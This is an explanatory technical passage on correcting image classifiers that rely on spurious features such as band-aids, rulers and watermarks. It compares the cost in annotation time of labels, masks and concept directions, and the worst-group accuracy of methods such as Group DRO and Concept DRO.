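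In this example, the correction removes the network's reliance on the ruler, which happened to cancel the band-aid's effect, and leaves its reliance on band-aids unchanged. The correction also helps in the worst case, where both features point to the wrong class, because the total there rises from −3 to −1. Alavi proves that, in the model, each further correction improves the worst case or leaves it unchanged, even if it harms other combinations of features.

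He then tested the prediction on photographs of birds with two misleading features, the background and a watermark. Correcting only the background lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Correcting only the watermark lowered accuracy on images with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy on the worst combination was 66.5% without correction, 93.4% and 85.8% with one feature corrected, and 98.2% with both.

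The effect was larger on pictures of cats and dogs with four planted features: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average when a correction removed a feature that had supported the right answer but left another that supported the wrong one. These conditions were unusually harsh because the network was learning from scratch and the planted features predicted the label better than the animals did.

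Alavi corrected the networks by training them on edited images in which the misleading feature no longer matched the label, and did not test mask penalties or concept directions. In the linear model, however, the loss of support depends only on which feature the network stops using, so the same problem could arise with either route. Corrections that act on pixels may have particular difficulty with several misleading features at once, because a single token, one of the small units into which a transformer divides its input, may carry information about several of them. *MiMu* (2025), a method for transformers that works on pixels or tokens, raises this possibility but leaves the interaction between such features to further research.

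### Checking for other biases

To check whether a correction has exposed another known bias, a developer can test the network on every combination of features. For band-aids and rulers, each test image needs four versions: with neither, with only a band-aid, with only a ruler, and with both. The developer then compares accuracy before and after the correction for each class and version, which reveals losses that an overall average would hide. With k features there are 2ᵏ versions, so four features require 16.

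Counting how often an inserted feature changes the predicted class can miss features that affect the network. When Alavi planted eight features in the pictures of cats and dogs, changing one of them rarely changed the prediction, because the other seven outweighed it. A test based on changed predictions detected none of the features in three of five training runs. Measuring the change in the network's score instead revealed all eight. He compared each change with the effect of harmless edits, such as a slight crop, because any edit can shift the score a little.

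These checks cover only features that someone has already identified. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, criticises evaluations that confirm a model avoids known shortcuts but don't test whether it now uses meaningful features. A developer can look for other spurious features by clustering the corrected network's latent relevances, as in the original search for biases. Heatmaps can mislead at this stage because they show each feature's relative share of the relevance. When the relevance of the band-aids disappears, a dark corner may stand out more even if the network relies on it no more than before. To check whether the reliance has grown, a developer can measure how much removing the dark corner changes the score, both before and after the correction.

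## What each annotation costs and which biases it reaches

The cost of an annotation depends on the time per image, the number of images and who does the work. A concept label takes much less time than a mask. The difference has shrunk since annotators began using *promptable segmentation models*, which outline an object when someone clicks on it, draws a box around it or names it.

### Measured times

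A yes/no label takes one or two seconds. *What's the Point* (2015) uses a figure of 1 second per class from earlier research. In *Looks Can be Deceiving* (2026), 187 annotators rated the damage to 74,128 buildings in aerial images. The median time per building outline ranged from 1.3 seconds for images from crewed aircraft to 2.0 seconds for drone images. The outlines were already drawn, and one screen often showed several buildings, so labelling separate photographs may take longer.

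Drawing an outline by hand takes about 79 seconds per object, 40 to 80 times as long as assigning a label. *What's the Point* and *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) both give the 79-second figure, probably from the same measurement. The second paper derives it from 22 hours of work per 1,000 objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. *Large-scale interactive object segmentation with human annotators* (2019) estimates 108 seconds for the COCO objects it examined.

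In that 2019 work, a program proposed a mask and annotators clicked on its errors. This took 34 seconds per object, and the masks were slightly more accurate than the hand-drawn COCO outlines. *Segment Anything* (2023) reports that the time per mask fell from 34 to 14 seconds as its model improved. Annotators could move on when a mask took more than 30 seconds, so the average leaves out some difficult objects. When they later worked on harder objects, the time rose back to 34 seconds.

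For video, *SAM 2* (2024) reports that annotation time fell from 37.8 to 4.5 seconds per frame. Much of that saving comes from carrying a mask over from one frame to the next, which isn't possible with unrelated photographs.

*Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* reports that a rectangle takes only 7 seconds to draw. A rectangle may be enough to mark a band-aid, since including some of the surrounding skin does no harm as long as the lesion stays outside.

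### Crowd workers and doctors

Anyone can recognise a band-aid or a ruler, so crowd workers can label or outline them. A doctor has to decide whether each feature is medically irrelevant, but usually only once. Doctors also have to annotate individual images when the feature is hard to distinguish from anatomy or disease.

The available timings for doctors come from outlining tumours and organs, which is harder than outlining most misleading features. In *Development and validation of an interpretable ensemble model*, two radiologists segmented breast tumours in 50 MRI cases. They averaged 15.3 minutes by hand and 2.8 minutes when they drew boxes and a segmentation model produced the masks. The 2.8 minutes probably don't include a senior radiologist's later check of the automatic masks. *Segment anything in medical images* found similar time savings of 82% and 83% for two experts outlining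 adrenal tumours in three-dimensional scans.

*Hybrid intelligence in medical image segmentation* also reports large time savings with two radiologists, but its figures conflict. In one part of the paper, the time for standard cases falls from 10–15 minutes to about 2.5 minutes, and in another it falls from 8–10 minutes to 30 seconds.

The amount of correction the masks need depends on the images. *Reducing manual workload in CT and MRI annotation* simulated annotators who draw one box and let SAM 2 outline the structure through the rest of the scan. They could accept 30% of the thigh bone masks in MRI and 53% of the liver tumour masks in CT unchanged.

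### A budget for 1,000 images

Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs, 8% of which show a band-aid. Masks are necessary only for those 80, but someone has to find them first. The cost of masks is therefore the cost of labels plus the drawing:

time = N · s + p · N · d

Here N is the number of images, s is the time to check one image, p is the share of images that contain the feature, and d is the time to draw one mask. The table uses s = 2 seconds and the drawing times above, and assumes one band-aid per affected photograph.

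| Annotation | Drawing time per mask (seconds) | Total at 8% affected (minutes) | Total at 50% affected (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | None | 33 | 33 |
| Labels and rectangles | 7 | 43 | 92 |
| Labels and masks, *Segment Anything* | 14 | 52 | 150 |
| Labels and masks, corrective clicks | 34 | 79 | 317 |
| Labels and hand-drawn outlines | 79 | 139 | 692 |

When the feature appears in 8% of images, annotating with hand-drawn outlines takes about four times as long as with labels alone, and masks drawn with *Segment Anything* take about 1.5 times as long. At 50%, the two methods take 21 and 4.5 times as long as labels. The gap is smaller for rare features because a larger share of the time goes into finding them, which both kinds of annotation require.

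Having several people check each photograph narrows the gap between labels and masks further. COCO used eight workers per image to avoid missing objects. If three people checked each of the 1,000 photographs and 8% were affected, labels would take 100 minutes and assisted masks 119.

If only a radiologist could outline the feature, and each outline took as long as outlining a breast tumour, the 80 masks would take about 20 hours by hand or 3.7 hours with assistance. Most single images would take far less time, but these estimates show how much the annotation time depends on who has to draw the masks.

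### Checking only the likely images

An initial concept direction can reduce the number of images someone has to check. Pahde and colleagues start with a few affected images, for example from a cluster of latent relevances, and compute a direction from them. They then rank the remaining images by the dot product of the direction with each image's activations. A person checks the highest-ranked images and corrects their labels, and the program uses the corrected labels to compute a better direction. They repeat this until the labels stop changing.

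They don't report how much time this saves. In an invented example where the 200 highest-ranked of 1,000 photographs contain 70 of the 80 band-aids, checking those 200 takes under 7 minutes, compared with 33 for the full set. The ten missing photographs are unlikely to be a random selection, so leaving them out would also skew the next direction. Checking a random 100 of the 800 lower-ranked photographs takes another 3 minutes and finds one or two of the missing band-aids on average, which shows what kind of image is ranked too low.

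The ranking can also correct existing labels. Pahde and colleagues show the highest-ranked examples among photographs without a ruler label and X-rays without a pacemaker label. These images did contain a ruler or pacemaker that earlier annotators had missed.

### Masks that nobody has to draw

A concept direction can also produce draft masks. Pahde and colleagues compute a heatmap for the direction and use Otsu's method to find the threshold that best separates the heatmap's high values from its low ones. The pixels above the threshold form the mask. A developer who already has concept labels therefore needs little more time than it takes to check the masks. At 2 seconds each, checking 80 masks takes less than 3 minutes.

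The draft mask can be wrong even when the direction is good, because it marks what the network responds to, which may be, for example, only the edge of the black microscope surround. A mask of the edge may still be enough for a correction, but it can't be used to cut out the whole surround and paste it into test images.

Segmentation models that accept text can produce masks without a direction. Elisha and colleagues used one to outline the visible parts of objects in 1,500 training images without manual annotation. They first ran it on 15,000 images, 30 from each of 500 classes, to find out which proposed parts it could locate. They kept the 1,852 parts that appeared in at least 15% of a class's images and covered enough of the object. Their masks mark the task evidence, but a developer could also enter "band-aid" or "ruler" to mark a misleading feature.

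Elisha and colleagues also describe where their method fails:

- Abstract concepts, such as the lion's aggressive behaviour, leave the mask empty.
- It finds fewer of the parts that cover less than 2% of an image. At 224 by 224 pixels, this is an area of about 32 by 32 pixels, and a timestamp or hospital tag can be smaller.
- In specialised fields such as medical or satellite imaging, the language model that proposes the concepts may use imprecise or incomplete terms. Elisha and colleagues recommend specialised language models or lists written by experts.

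The last problem matters less if the developer already knows the misleading feature and can name it, but the segmentation model still has to detect that feature in that kind of image.

*SAM 3* (2025) describes a newer model that takes a short phrase and outlines every matching object in an image. It should return no mask when nothing matches, so it can find the affected images and draw the masks in one step. Annotators of its training data could reject phrases that don't describe a set of objects, such as "blue". A bluish tint is therefore as difficult to mask with a text prompt as by hand.

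### Yes/no answers about masks and learned features

Checking a mask is much faster than drawing one. In *Scaling up instance annotation via label propagation* (2021), a segmentation model proposes masks for unlabelled images, and a program groups similar masks of the same class. People accept or reject a few masks in each group, and their answers apply to the whole group. This produced a million masks in 290 hours, about 1 second per mask, compared with 80 seconds for a COCO outline. The masks were similar in quality to manual annotations. The method depends on having many similar masks, so it would save less time on a collection with 80 band-aids.

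A program can also do some of the checking. *SAM 3* used language models trained on human answers to judge whether each mask was good and whether any object was missing, which more than doubled the annotation speed. On mask quality, the models matched the majority human answer 77.7% of the time. Individual annotators matched it 75.0% of the time, so people often disagree even on simple questions about masks.

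A developer could ask the same kind of question about a heatmap, namely whether the highlighted region matters for the task. If the answer is no, that region can serve as a draft mask, because it is the one to exclude. But the timings above come from outlines of objects, and a scattered heatmap may be harder to judge.

A person can also answer questions about what the network has learned instead of about individual images. In the method of Neuhaus and colleagues, someone judges 128 preselected principal components. Their correction, SpuFix, then sets positive activations along the components judged spurious to zero and leaves negative ones unchanged, so the spurious feature can no longer count in favour of the class. The number of answers depends on the number of components, not the size of the dataset. A person could also judge a network's prototypes (typical examples with which it compares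 each image), giving one answer for each. A faint bias may still have no component or prototype of its own.

### Using the labels to balance groups

Correcting a network with concept labels does not require a concept direction. Combined with the class labels, concept labels divide the training data into groups, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) then trains the network to reduce its error on the group where it performs worst.

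Suppose 95% of waterbird images show water and have an average loss of 0.1, while the 5% that show land have an average loss of 2. The overall average is only 0.195, so ordinary training may do little to lower the second group's loss. Group DRO directly minimizes that loss, which the network can lower only by using something other than the background.

*Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares several methods that use such groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent on Waterbirds and on the celebrity portraits, where gender is the misleading feature.

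| Method | Labels for the misleading feature | Waterbirds | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 62.6 | 47.7 |
| GEORGE, which finds groups by clustering | None | 76.2 | 54.9 |
| AFR, which retrains the last layer | 5% of the validation images | 86.6 | 77.5 |
| AFR | All validation images | 90.4 | 82.0 |
| SSA, which learns to predict the missing labels | 5% of the validation images | 87.1 | 86.7 |
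| SSA | All validation images | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| Group DRO | All training and validation images | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Concept DRO | None, but 100 generated images | 88.8 | 88.0 |

Labelling all of the roughly 20,000 validation images in the portraits dataset at 2 seconds each would take 11 hours, while labelling 5% would take about 33 minutes. The additional labels raised SSA's worst-group accuracy by only 3.1 points on the portraits and 1.9 on Waterbirds. Group DRO needs labels for the training images as well.

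These methods also work for non-local biases. On digits whose colour predicted their class, Yang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 0% with ordinary training and 74.7% with Group DRO. They didn't test brightness, but Group DRO should work for it too because it never uses the feature's location.

Group balancing requires examples in the groups that contradict the correlation. The ISIC collection has no malignant lesions with coloured patches, so training can't reduce the error on that group. A concept direction doesn't need that group, because a developer can compute it from benign photographs alone. Balancing can also lower average accuracy, which on Waterbirds fell from 97.3% with ordinary training to 92.0% with Group DRO.

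### Concept examples from an image generator

Concept DRO, the last method in the table, replaces manual labels with generated pictures. For Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce 25 pictures each of bamboo trees, broadleaf trees, oceans and lakes. They trained a linear classifier on a biased network's activations for these pictures to separate land from water. They then scored every real photograph along the classifier's direction and used a statistical model to divide the scores into two groups. Group DRO used these groups in place of labels.

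Here the direction only has to detect the feature, and classifier directions are well suited to that. On Waterbirds, an average of 76% of the images the method assigned to a group belonged there, and it found 84% of each group's members. Yet on both Waterbirds and the portraits, worst-group accuracy with the method's labels was only about one point lower than with correct labels.

What the pictures showed mattered more than how many there were. With four pictures, the method still did better than GEORGE on both datasets, and with 40 it was close to methods that use validation labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.5% with pictures that closely matched the dataset, 80.1% with less specific ones, and 53.1% with generic ones. Generic pictures therefore did worse than ordinary training, which reached 62.6%. On the portraits, moderately specific pictures did about as well as closely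 matched ones, but generic ones lowered accuracy to 75.6%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that concept sets don't need meticulous curation, but the 8-point loss on Waterbirds partly contradicts this. They knew the land backgrounds were bamboo and broadleaf forests, which means someone had looked at the data. A developer can guard against a poor prompt by checking the inferred labels of 100 real images, which takes a few minutes.

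A program can also make the examples. For the coloured digits, Yang and colleagues painted ordinary digits in each colour. They didn't test medical images, for which a general image generator may produce unrealistic examples.

### Which biases each annotation can reach

The table covers the four groups of misleading features and the case where the feature is a property of the object itself. Its last two columns rely on concept labels.

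| Misleading feature | Mask | Concept direction | Balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate object, such as a band-aid | Yes | Yes, if the direction is accurate | Yes, if the feature occurs in every class |
| Mark across the task evidence, such as ink on a lesion | Only by also hiding evidence | Yes, if the network encodes the two separately | Yes, under the same condition |
| Change to the whole image, such as brightness | No | Yes in convolutional networks, but hardly in the transformer tested | Probably, but untested for brightness |
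| Invisible trace, such as a hidden message | No useful outline | Yes, if the labels don't depend on sight | Probably, with such labels |
| Property of the right object, such as its colour | No | Possibly, if the property has its own direction | Yes for coloured digits |

The labeling time assumes the annotator can see the feature. Nobody can see a hidden message, and a slight brightening is hard to judge without a comparison. If annotators guess, the images they mark as affected will on average be no different from the rest, so more labels won't help.

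If scanner records show which device took each X-ray, a program can use them to label the whole collection in seconds. But these labels identify the scanner rather than the brightness of its images. If one scanner is in an intensive care unit, its images also show sicker patients, so a direction computed from the labels would include signs of disease. Computing the direction from images of a single class helps only partly, because patients with the same diagnosis can differ in severity.

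Inserting the feature provides exact labels with almost no work. Pahde and colleagues obtained their brightness labels this way. However, the developer has to know what feature to insert, and the inserted version has to match the real one. For a hidden message, a program can label the images by reading the last digits, but clearing those digits from every image would be simpler than correcting the network.

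### When masks are the better purchase

Masks are a good choice for a feature with a clear outline, especially if a few are enough. Friedrich and colleagues found that the input-gradient penalty needed only a few dozen masks on images of digits and clothes with grey swatches, while the counterexample method needed considerably more. Photographs of skin may need more masks than these simple images.

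If 50 masks are enough, drawing them with a segmentation model takes about 12 minutes. Finding 50 photographs that contain the feature means checking about 625 if 8% of the photographs contain it, which takes 21 minutes. If half contain it, the search takes about 3 minutes. Computing a concept direction from 50 positive examples requires the same search, so masks add only the 12 minutes of drawing.

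The same masks are also needed for testing, both to paste band-aids into other photographs and to calculate the relevance share. Masks are worth trying in a vision transformer like the one where concept directions had almost no effect.

The extra time is harder to justify when only a specialist can draw the masks. At the 2.8 minutes per mask measured for breast tumours, a radiologist would need 2.3 hours to draw 50, so it makes sense to try a concept direction first.
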